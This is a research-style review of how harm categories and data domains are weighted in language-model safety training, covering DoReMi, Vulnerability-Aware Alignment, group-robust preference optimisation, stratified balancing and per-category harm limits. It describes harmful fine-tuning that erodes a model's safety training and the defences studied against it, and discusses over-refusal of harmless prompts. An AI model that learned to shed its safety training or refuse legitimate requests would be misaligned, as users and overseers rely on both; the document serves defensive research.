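A developer could look for these effects by briefly training copies of the model with extra weight on one category at a time, then measuring every category on held-out prompts. Fourteen categories would require 14 short runs and give 196 estimated effects. The estimates may be rough, since the step-by-step formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in loss on pretraining domains but only 42% when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on nine instruction tasks. It did better on tasks with written answers (73%) than on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks (17%), which is mildly encouraging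 for safety data.

### Unstable weights and a strong web-only baseline

*Harnessing the Potential*, from July 2026, instead criticises DoReMi for its unstable weights, which swing sharply throughout the run in the paper's plots. Because pretraining rarely repeats a text, DoReMi measures the losses on new examples at every step, and the differences between batches keep shifting the weights.

Xie and colleagues had reported that the weights were fairly stable after 50,000 steps. The two findings may be compatible, because their plot shows a moving average over roughly the last 100 values, which would hide short swings. DoReMi also returns averaged weights, so the swings distort the result most when the run is too short for them to cancel out.

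The proposed alternative, ByDoRe, treats the right mixture as uncertain. A small network takes the current loss on each domain as input and outputs a probability distribution over possible mixtures. Each training step uses a mixture sampled from that distribution, and the network learns to favour mixtures that lower the loss on a validation set. The mean of the distribution becomes the final set of weights. These weights are smoother, but ByDoRe drops the worst-group objective, so it does not specifically protect neglected domains.

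The comparison used 17 domains of The Pile, with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens for each mixture. These are the average scores on 13 benchmarks:

| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | 45.75 |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83 |
| DoReMi | 47.94 |
| ByDoRe | 48.50 |

The second row shows that training only on web pages gave almost the entire gain that DoReMi did, so DoReMi's balance among the other domains added about a tenth of a point on these benchmarks. A model trained only on web pages would presumably do badly on GitHub, but none of the 13 benchmarks tests code.

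DoReMi fared better in a second experiment, where the training data came only from GitHub and a collection of company emails. It scored 38.2, close to ByDoRe's 38.4 and above the 37.7 of the hand-set weights. Three methods that predict good mixtures from small runs scored between 33.2 and 35.7.

### Is the cost 8% or threefold?

Zhang (2026) says in *DomainPilot* that DoReMi triples training compute, which seems to contradict the 8% that Xie and colleagues report. The difference probably comes from the size of the proxy model.

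A training step takes about three times as much compute as simply measuring the loss. DoReMi trains the reference and the proxy, and also has to measure the reference's loss at every proxy step. If all the runs have the same number of steps, the extra compute as a share of the main run is roughly

$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{\text{parameters in the proxy}}{\text{parameters in the main model}}$$

This gives 8% extra compute for an 8-billion-parameter main model with a 280-million-parameter proxy, and 29% with a 1-billion-parameter proxy. If the proxy is as large as the main model, the extra is 233%, so the total is a little over three times the compute of ordinary training. Chen and colleagues' comparison with stratified sampling had this higher overhead because it used 160-million-parameter models throughout. Safety fine-tuning could also need a full-size proxy if the developer has no smaller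 version of the model, though tripling the compute of a short fine-tuning run may still be practical.

Zhang also says that DoReMi has only been tested with 30 billion tokens, but the settings Xie and colleagues give work out to about 105 billion.

*Harnessing the Potential* puts DoReMi's search at 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, 87 times as many as ByDoRe's. The final model would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations to train, so DoReMi's search would add about 0.2%. The search estimate may be too low, however, because the DoReMi mixture in this comparison has the same weights for Pile-CC and Wikipedia, to two decimal places, as the one Xie and colleagues published, and finding that one would have taken about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Reusing published weights takes almost no computation, but only developers with the same domains can do it.

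### Current practice and the missing safety tests

According to Zhang, companies still set most of their mixtures by hand. Zhang offers no survey to support this, but the mixture that *DomainPilot* starts from is hand-tuned, and *Harnessing the Potential* gives GPT-3 and Llama 2 as earlier examples. GLaM and PaLM, two Google models, instead used weights tuned on downstream tasks. Xie and colleagues warn that this can require training thousands of models, and that the weights may suit only those tasks.

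Part of the reason for keeping mixtures fixed is engineering. Large training systems read data from disk in long, continuous stretches, and Zhang points out that changing the proportions within each batch can interrupt these reads and leave processors idle. DoReMi's main run avoids this problem because its weights never change.

*DomainPilot* comes closest to safety training, because safety is one of the eight domains in its fine-tuning data. Zhang fitted a curve to each domain's loss and used the curves to adjust the mixture for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, giving 25% more weight to tasks that use a computer terminal and 8% less to chat. Scores rose from 23.2 to 27.0 on a coding test and from 54.5 to 58.1 on a test of tool use. The curves fitted poorly, so it's hard to know whether using them caused the gains. The published list of changes covers five domains and leaves out safety, and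 the benchmarks test only knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use. It's therefore unclear whether the safety domain lost weight to make room for the gains elsewhere, or whether the model became less safe.

Xie and colleagues suggest that DoReMi could make models fairer by improving results for minority groups. That would depend on the groups matching the domains, but a dialect that makes up a small part of Pile-CC, for example, has no domain of its own.

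Changing the domain weights could make a model safer in some harm categories and less safe in others. With the 280M proxy's weights, PubMed Central fell from about 11 billion tokens to half a billion. A model trained on less biomedical text might be less able to help with biological weapons, but it might also give worse answers to someone asking about an overdose. Perplexity and question-answering scores can't show whether either effect occurs. To test this directly, one could pretrain two models that differ only in their domain weights, give both the same safety training, and compare their unsafe rates in every harm category.

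## Applying worst-group weighting to safety training

The closest published test of group DRO on safety data uses it to defend against later fine-tuning. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, which can undo the model's safety training even if the data is harmless. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* that some safety examples lose their effect more easily than others. Their method, VAA, uses group DRO to strengthen the effect of these fragile examples before the customer's training begins.

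### Finding the examples a model forgets

To find the fragile examples, Chen, Han and colleagues simulate a customer. They take a model that has finished safety training and fine-tune it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, mixed with 10% harmful examples. At $T$ points during the run, they check the model's answers to the original safety prompts. For each prompt $i$ they count

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[h_i^t > h_i^0\big]$$

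where $h_i^t$ is 1 if the answer at check $t$ is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and $h_i^0$ is the same label before fine-tuning. An example with a count of one or more goes into the "vulnerable" group. The rest form the "invulnerable" group.

A simulated customer is useful only if real customers' data makes the model forget the same examples. Chen, Han and colleagues found that the forgotten examples overlapped heavily when they varied the share of harmful data and when they changed the fine-tuning task. They also found that the loss on these examples is more sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters, which may explain why the model forgets them first.

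However, the count misses prompts that the model already answers harmfully before fine-tuning. Their labels can't rise, so their count is zero, and examples that safety training never fixed join the invulnerable group. Judging errors also add up, because one harmful label is enough to put an example in the vulnerable group. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, independently at each of ten checks, about 18% of the examples that never failed would end up in that group.

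### Training against a shifted model

VAA then repeats safety training, using EXP3 to choose between these two groups at each step. The loss it uses for group $g$ is

$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_g(\theta) + \lambda\,L_g(\theta + \epsilon_g)$$

Here $\epsilon_g$ is a small, fixed-size change to the model's parameters in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. It simulates the damage that later fine-tuning might do. Over the run, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so training starts with the ordinary loss and ends with the loss of the shifted model alone.

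This could help with the memorisation problem, where every group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has no meaningful differences in loss to base its weights on. Suppose both groups have a loss of 0.1 at the start of training, and by the end the shift raises it to 0.8 for vulnerable examples and 0.2 for invulnerable ones. The vulnerable group's loss is then four times as high, so that group gains weight.

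### Fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning

Chen, Han and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 safety examples from a version of BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned the models on one of four tasks, again with 10% harmful data. The tasks were sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), news classification (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general instructions (AlpacaEval). Their harmful score is the percentage of responses, across all test prompts, that a moderation model classified as unsafe.

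The table gives the scores for Llama. RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster are earlier defences that also act during safety training.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| RepNoise | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
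| VAA | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

VAA had the lowest harmful score on every task, and average task accuracy rose slightly, from 56.2% to 56.8%. It also lowered the harmful score on SST-2 from 23.1 to 12.4 when the customer's data was entirely harmless. On Qwen2.5, VAA lowered the score after five passes through the fine-tuning data from 33.1 to 22.1, even though the groups came from the Llama model. Even with VAA, the Llama model still gave harmful answers to a quarter of the test prompts on average.

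The sampling error is probably larger than the stated 1,000 test prompts would suggest. A score of 32.87% is impossible with exactly 1,000 prompts, and nearly all the scores in the main comparison match whole numbers of prompts out of 502. With 502 prompts, the 95% interval for VAA's score on SST-2 runs from about 16.7% to 23.7%. The gains on the first three tasks are well outside sampling error, but the 3.4-point gain on AlpacaEval could be chance. The tables also don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

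### How much the groups contribute

VAA combines group DRO with the parameter shift, so the main results don't show what group DRO achieves by itself. Further tests on SST-2 partly separate their effects.

| Training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Full VAA | 20.0 |
| VAA with 10% of group labels swapped | 21.1 |
| VAA without groups | 26.4 |
| Inverse-frequency sampling | 28.6 |
| Vulnerable examples only | 29.3 |
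| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 |
| Invulnerable examples only | 34.0 |

The version without groups appears to have kept the parameter shift. If so, the shift accounts for about half of VAA's gain over ordinary training, and the groups account for the other half. Swapping 10% of the labels made a difference small enough to be sampling error. This suggests that the groups don't have to be perfect, though more than 10% of harm labels could easily be wrong.

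The result for inverse-frequency sampling is harder to interpret. This method oversamples the smaller group, usually so that both groups are drawn equally often, which is stratified sampling. Chen, Han and colleagues expect VAA's weights to become equal too if training goes well, yet VAA's score was 8.6 points lower. The changing weights may have helped by focusing training on different groups at different times. Or the simpler sampling methods may have run without the parameter shift, which would make the comparison unfair. Training with the shift and fixed equal sampling would show whether adapting the weights is worth the extra work.

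VAA takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training, and the increase comes entirely from the extra calculations for the shift. Chen, Han and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trains in under an hour on four graphics processors. The simulated customer run requires additional computation, although the Qwen2.5 result suggests that a developer might be able to reuse the groups for another model.

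### Vulnerable examples are not a harm category

Each of the two groups mixes prompts from different harm categories, so VAA can lower a category's weight without measuring the effect on that category. The table shows an invented safety set of 2,000 prompts, 400 of them in the vulnerable group. Its last column gives each category's share of the draws when half the draws come from the vulnerable group.

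| Category | Prompts | Vulnerable prompts | Original share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 300 | 50% | 59.4% |
| Hate | 880 | 70 | 44% | 34.1% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 10 | 5% | 4.1% |
| Weapons | 20 | 20 | 1% | 2.5% |

Fraud gains the most weight because it supplies most of the vulnerable prompts. Weapons is the most fragile category, since the model forgets every weapons prompt. It still gets only 2.5% of the draws, whereas group DRO over the four categories would start it at 25%. The weight on self-harm falls, even though its ten vulnerable prompts might all concern a single subject that needs more training.

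The published tables report one overall harmful score for each setting, so they can't show whether any category became less safe. This matters because fine-tuning weakens safety more in some categories than in others. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports results for ten categories, and the three models it tested were especially likely to answer harmful requests about fraud and privacy after fine-tuning. Its defence, which does not use group DRO, reduced harmful answers in all ten categories. The same breakdown for VAA would show whether protecting vulnerable examples also protects the weakest categories.

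VAA's two measures, harmful answers and task accuracy, also leave out refusals of legitimate requests. A model that learned to refuse anything related to medicines would get a better harmful score with no change in its accuracy at classifying film reviews.

Depending on whose data it is, a high loss can also be a reason to lower an example's weight. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a defence that does this during a customer's fine-tuning, because harmful examples tend to have a high loss. On SST-2 with 30% harmful data, the harmful score was 11.2 without these weights and 1.2 with them, though the set-up differs too much for a comparison with VAA. A high loss in a developer's own safety set may mean that the model hasn't learned to answer safely, whereas in a customer's upload it may mean that the model is still unlikely to give the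 harmful answers in the data. Group DRO would then strengthen the attack by giving that data more weight.

### Group-robust preference optimisation

VAA trains on written safe answers. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same worst-group objective to preference pairs. Group-robust preference optimisation replaces each group's ordinary loss with a preference loss, such as the DPO loss:

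$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta} \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big)\Big]$$

The algorithm draws pairs at random from the whole data set, so it samples large groups more often. To correct for this, it multiplies the loss of each pair by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the total number of pairs and $N_g$ is the number in the pair's group. It uses the scaled loss to update the group's weight, then multiplies the pair's gradient by the new weight and by $N/N_g$ again.

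For a safety set with 50 weapons pairs among 10,000, the multiplier would be 200. At the start of DPO, every pair has a loss of 0.69, so with a step size of 0.001 a single weapons pair would raise the weight on weapons by 15% before rescaling. The next weapons pair might not appear for another 200 draws. The correction is right on average, but one mislabelled pair could have a large effect on a rare category.

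The DPO loss makes that risk worse because its gradient is larger for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. If the model prefers the better answer by a margin of 2 inside $\sigma$, a correctly labeled pair's gradient carries a factor of 0.12. If the labels are swapped, the factor is 0.88, about seven times as large. The group weight then multiplies this larger gradient.

### A compromise between the average and the worst group

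Pure worst-group training can be too cautious, as Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore offer a version that mixes the two aims:

$$L_\chi(\theta) = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta) + \chi \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The developer chooses the fixed weights $\mu_g$ and the parameter $\chi$, which runs from 0 for the weighted average to 1 for the worst group alone. Group $g$ then receives the weight $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi q_g$. With equal fixed weights, the first term works much like the uniform share in DoReMi's update.

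In the earlier example with 9,000 fraud prompts and 1,000 self-harm prompts, model A had losses of 1.0 and 2.0, while model B had 1.2 and 1.3. If the fixed weights match each group's share of the data, the combined loss is $1.10 + 0.90\chi$ for model A and $1.21 + 0.09\chi$ for model B. Model B has the lower combined loss once $\chi$ exceeds about 0.14, so even a small emphasis on the worst group can change which model training favours.

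The fixed weights also let the objective account for severity, which ordinary group DRO doesn't do. A developer could set $\mu_g$ to 0.4 for weapons and 0.2 for each of three other categories. Weapons would then keep some extra influence even when another category had the highest loss. But the formula doesn't determine how many cases of fraud should count as much as one case of help with a weapon.

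In a later version of their work, Ramesh and colleagues varied $\chi$ in a synthetic test. As they increased it from 0 to 1, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose. They leave how to choose $\chi$ for a particular use to future research.

### Better results for the worst-off country

The main experiment by Ramesh and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country and asked for the opinion of people there. The preferred answer was the most common choice in that country, and the rejected answer was another choice picked at random.

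They used a different preference loss here, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of rewarding an ever larger one:

$$\Big(h(y^+) - h(y^-) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Averaged over five runs, the worst-off country had lower loss and higher accuracy at ranking answer pairs with group-robust training than with ordinary preference training. Group-robust training also narrowed the gap in loss between countries. Most of the extra weight went to groups 2 and 5, which had the lowest accuracy before preference training.

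If the groups follow the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, group 5 is Japan, which had the most data. Inverse-frequency weights would have reduced its influence on training. A developer who gave extra weight only to rare harm categories could similarly underweight a common category that is difficult for the model.

In synthetic tests with two groups and 20 runs per setting, Ramesh and colleagues compared group-robust training, which adapts the group weights, with inverse-frequency weighting. When the groups differed only in size, inverse-frequency weighting did about as well, and in one case exactly as well. When they also differed in difficulty, group-robust training had a clearer advantage in worst-group loss. The researchers expect it to bring little benefit when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

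A lower worst-group loss didn't always lead to better choices. In one set-up, group-robust training with the fixed-gap loss reduced the worst group's validation loss, but the resulting model chose worse actions than one trained the ordinary way, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The version with the DPO loss did better in that set-up. Both losses depend only on the gap between two answers, so neither would reliably show when a model's refusals become less likely while its preference loss improves.

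### From opinions to harms

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that groups could also be topics, including helpful and harmful instances, but tested only populations. Their weighted loss, correction for group size and mixing parameter would all work with harm categories, but their way of putting the group's name in the prompt would not.

Naming the country in a prompt specifies whose opinion the model should give, so two countries can have different preferred answers to the same question. Someone asking for help with a weapon, however, won't label the request as a weapons prompt. If the category's name appeared in every training prompt, the model might learn to rely on it and behave less safely when it was missing. Training should therefore use the category label to set the weights but leave it out of the model's input.

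The conflicts between groups are different too. People in Egypt and Japan can disagree about which answer is better, but answering safely about fraud doesn't usually conflict with answering safely about weapons. In safety training, a stronger conflict is between harmful requests and legitimate ones that resemble them. Training could account for this conflict by treating harmless prompts about each sensitive subject as a separate group. If the model started refusing harmless questions about medicines, the loss for that group would rise and the group would get more weight.

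### Related work in reinforcement learning

No published paper seems to apply group DRO with harm categories as the groups and report the unsafe rate for each category. This also seems true of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a score called a reward. The necessary parts exist separately. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard worst-group objective, but its groups are reasoning problems of different difficulty. *TPO* (2026) applies distributionally robust training to preferences to serve different user populations and settings.

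*ARES* (2026), an automated system that attacks a model to find its weaknesses and then repairs them, comes closest to adaptive weights for harm categories. It begins by sampling attack components equally. When an attack succeeds, it raises the weight of the category, such as deception and manipulation, and of the specific instance, such as creating deepfakes. This should direct later attacks towards weak categories. However, the weights depend on successful attacks rather than the model's loss on a fixed set of prompts. With this kind of rule, a category can gain weight simply because the system attacks it more often, unless the rule corrects for the number of attempts, as EXP3 does.

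Other safety methods take the worst case within a single answer. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a moderation tool scores each answer to a harmful prompt on topics such as harassment and violence. The reward is 1 if the highest score $s_{\max}$ is below 0.1, and $1-s_{\max}$ otherwise. An answer that scores 0.7 on violence gets a reward of 0.3 even if it scores zero on every other topic. Using the highest score prevents low scores on some topics from offsetting a high score on another, but it doesn't give violence prompts more weight when the model handles them badly.

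*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives more weight to the most harmful answers and reports better harmlessness on unfamiliar prompts than a method that controls only average harm. It doesn't use harm categories, so the worst answers could all come from one category or from many. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) does use separate rewards by category, but for only two categories, harmful and benign prompts.

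GRPO in that title stands for group relative policy optimisation, where a "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt. The model learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, uses eight answers per prompt and makes training more sensitive to an unusually bad answer.

Worst-category weights can have little effect when the model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers to a prompt are unsafe and receive a reward of zero, there is no difference to learn from, however much weight the category has. In a category where each answer has a 95% chance of being unsafe, this would happen for about two thirds of prompts. The worst category would take most of the training budget but provide little signal. A developer might first need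 to train the model on written safe answers so that it produces some safe answers of its own.

### What developers report

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives one example of current practice. It describes reinforcement learning on safety tasks that cover every harm category in the company's policy. The tasks include single questions, longer conversations, attempts to bypass safeguards and tool use, with both harmful and harmless requests. Covering every category does not determine how training is divided among categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and the report's account of safety training does not describe giving more weight to the category on which the model does worst.

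Reflection also increased the size of the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method. It reports that refusals of permissible requests fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Because these are overall figures, the lower pass rate could reflect a slight decline in every category or a serious one in a few.

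Other developers may adjust category weights without publishing the details. The technique is already used to train capabilities. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate software through the screen, gives extra training to the kinds of application where the agent does badly. Part of the training budget always follows the original mix of tasks, and the rest goes to weak areas, up to a limit for each. The sampler ignores areas with too few valid results or too many technical errors, and it moves none of the budget until at least two areas have reliable estimates.

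These rules would suit harm categories too, since small samples and unreliable judges can make a category look weak.

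## Fixed balancing and per-category limits as alternatives

Group DRO recalculates each harm category's weight throughout training. A developer could instead fix the weights before training starts, usually by giving every category an equal share. A developer could also set a maximum unsafe rate for each category and add weight only to the categories where the model exceeds it.

### Equal shares of a small safety set

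Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of fixed balancing on harm categories in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a few safety examples, chosen from a pool of 2,483 either at random or equally from every harm category. A scoring model rated the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). With no safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

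| Added safety examples | Random | Stratified | Stratified, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Stratified selection helped most at 150 examples, where it lowered the score by 0.16. The effect was much smaller at every other size and was close to zero at 1,000. This makes sense if the benefit comes from covering rare categories. A random sample of 150 has about a one in five chance of missing a category that makes up 1% of the pool, while a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten examples from it.

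The number of safety examples mattered more than how Pham and colleagues chose them. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, an improvement more than three times as large as that from stratifying 150 examples. But larger safety sets also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, which limits how many examples a developer can add.

The last column combines stratification with a second change, keeping only examples that refuse a harmful request. At 100 examples, nearly all the improvement over random selection came from the second change. Pham and colleagues also tried the combined method on four other models, with 50 and 100 examples. It beat random selection in all eight comparisons, though in one the scores were 0.70 and 0.72.

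These scores are averages, so they can't show whether results improved for the rare categories. Pham and colleagues leave adaptive sampling to future work. The nearest comparison is in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, where adaptive weights beat inverse-frequency sampling, but its groups were not harm categories.

Fixed balancing is also used to train guard models. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model on prompts and answers covering nine risk types. They sampled by category so that common risks wouldn't dominate and rare ones would stay in the data. They also fixed the proportions of safe, unsafe and borderline examples. These steps cut the data from about 1.12 million examples to 812,000.

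The finished guard scored higher on average than a competing guard twice its size, but this is weak evidence that the balancing helped, because Liu, Miao and colleagues tested several parts of their method separately but never trained a version on unbalanced data. They also gave extra training to examples that the guard repeatedly misjudged, so balancing categories in advance can be combined with adapting to difficult examples later.

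### Simple balancing against group DRO

Outside safety training, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) carefully compares group DRO with stratified sampling and with subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for four classification data sets. CivilComments, the only one not described earlier, is used to classify online comments as toxic or not.

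| Data set | Ordinary training | Stratified sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, group DRO and stratified sampling both average 81.3, and subsampling averages 82.2.

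Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. The misleading clue, a negative word such as "never", appears in few examples, so a model has to learn much more than the clue anyway. Subsampling removes the benefit of relying on the clue but throws away about 96% of the data. Group DRO can adjust the weights less drastically. If they are right, adaptive weights are most useful when a category's poor performance has little to do with its size.

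Subsampling was also the fastest method, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for stratified sampling and 39 for group DRO. It was the only one that hardly depended on early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters. Without those safeguards, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12.0 for stratified sampling and 10.3 for group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues normally kept the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5 to 65.6, well below the 73.5 that ordinary training reached when they chose by the worst group. For a developer, measuring every harm category before choosing a checkpoint could therefore matter more than using the labels to set training weights.

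Later work by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found a problem with simple balancing. They balanced the classes that a model had to predict, such as blond and dark hair, without using the smaller groups inside them. On CelebA and CivilComments, both resampling and loss scaling improved worst-group accuracy at first, but that accuracy collapsed during long training runs. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rarest examples, which the model sees repeatedly.

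Subsampling avoided the collapse but harmed a small group within a large class. On Waterbirds, shrinking the larger class to less than a third of its size also removed most of its few birds on unusual backgrounds. A safety set could have the same problem. If the self-harm category has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them about cutting, and the smallest category has 50, subsampling self-harm to 50 prompts would leave about five about cutting.

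LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards some of the larger class, then samples the classes equally. Suppose a safety set has 10,000 fraud prompts and 50 weapons prompts. Equal sampling from the full set draws each weapons prompt about 100 times in 10,000 draws. If the developer first cuts the fraud prompts to 500 and makes one pass of 550 draws, each weapons prompt appears five or six times. This method beat the other forms of balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but subsampling did better on CelebA.

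*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice of balancing method greatly changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but barely changed average accuracy. The results of fixed balancing also depend on how the groups are defined. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), with some groupings, both resampling and group DRO produced lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

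In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO usually beat a method that retrains only a model's last layer, on training sets of about 800 images. Two methods that use explanations of the model's decisions did better still. All these experiments make fixed balancing a serious alternative, but they involved classifiers, so they don't settle which method protects harm categories better. Stratified sampling was also hard to beat in Aioli's tests on pretraining domains.

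### A limit for each category

Neither equal weights nor worst-group weights take account of how much harm is acceptable. Limits do. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's general training loss, $H_g(\theta)$ its unsafe rate in category $g$, and $\tau_g$ the highest rate the developer will accept there. The problem is then

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_g(\theta) \le \tau_g \text{ for every } g$$

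The usual way to solve this is to turn each limit into a penalty with its own multiplier $\lambda_g$, which can't be negative:

$$L(\theta) + \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big(H_g(\theta) - \tau_g\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The model takes a step to lower the whole expression, and then each multiplier moves according to how far its category is from its limit:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_g + \eta\,(H_g - \tau_g)\big)$$

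The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model is inside it. The next table shows six checks on an invented model, with a step size of 10 and both multipliers starting at zero.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons unsafe rate (limit 1%) | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Weapons multiplier | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
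| Fraud unsafe rate (limit 5%) | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Fraud multiplier | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

By the last check, fraud no longer adds to the penalty, although its unsafe rate is eight times that of weapons. The weapons multiplier is still high because it builds up over time and falls slowly. This slow decline can push the model further than the limit requires, perhaps by making it refuse harmless questions about weapons.

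An unsafe rate changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. A developer could instead train the model on the log loss of written safe answers, scaled by the multiplier, and use the judged unsafe rate to set the multiplier.

Group DRO turns out to be a special case in which all categories share one limit $t$, and training tries to make $t$ as low as possible. The penalised objective is then

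$$t + \sum_g \lambda_g (L_g - t) = t\Big(1 - \sum_g \lambda_g\Big) + \sum_g \lambda_g L_g$$

If the multipliers did not sum to one, changing $t$ could lower the expression without limit. They therefore have to sum to one, which makes them mixture weights.

That restriction matters when the developer considers every category's unsafe rate acceptable. Suppose the rates are 0.5% for weapons, 0.8% for self-harm, 1% for fraud and 3% for insults. With separate limits, every multiplier would fall to zero. With group DRO, equal starting weights and a step size of 10, insults would have 96% of the weight after 20 updates if the rates stayed the same, even if the 3% were all false alarms from the judge. Subtracting a target from each category's rate and setting negative differences to zero would stop the growth, but the weights would then stay fixed and still sum to one.

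Limits have a similar problem when the model can't meet one. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe weapons answers and the limit is 1%, the weapons multiplier in the example above keeps rising by at least 0.1 per check, and the penalty eventually overwhelms the general loss. The safety experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps its multiplier at a fixed maximum. A cap prevents the penalty from growing this large, but the model still exceeds the limit, so someone should check the judge, the data and the limit itself when a multiplier stays at its cap.

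*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that multiplier methods may never settle on a model that meets all the limits, even when the limits are achievable. It also proves that, under certain conditions, these methods come close to meeting the limits and to the best possible loss, even for non-convex models. A developer still has to test whether the finished model meets the limits.

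### From one safety limit to many

Safety training often uses a single limit for all harms combined. Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) adapted this idea to DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* and tested several multipliers on Llama 2 7B, with a limit of 0 on the harm score.

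| Training | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a limit | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Multiplier of 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Multiplier of 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

The smaller multiplier met the limit and kept more of the helpfulness. However, the harm scores of individual answers averaged −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.7. Although the average met the limit, about 49% of the scores would be above zero if they were normally distributed, and the scoring model is trained to score unsafe answers above zero.

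*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a training run in which the multiplier rose while average harm exceeded the limit and fell afterwards, all within 20 steps. Raising the limit, which the developer picks, made the model more helpful but less harmless.

Several limits help only if they separate the harms that matter. *MultiRisk* (2025) maximises helpfulness under three limits, but one covers the average score for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. A 3% limit on that average would allow scores of 0%, 0% and 9% as well as 3% for each harm.

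Limits can also control refusals of harmless prompts. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that handle images and text under two limits, one on helping with harmful requests and one on refusing benign ones, each with its own multiplier. If the model refuses too many benign requests, the second multiplier rises and increases the penalty for refusing them. The same approach would extend to a pair of limits for each sensitive subject.

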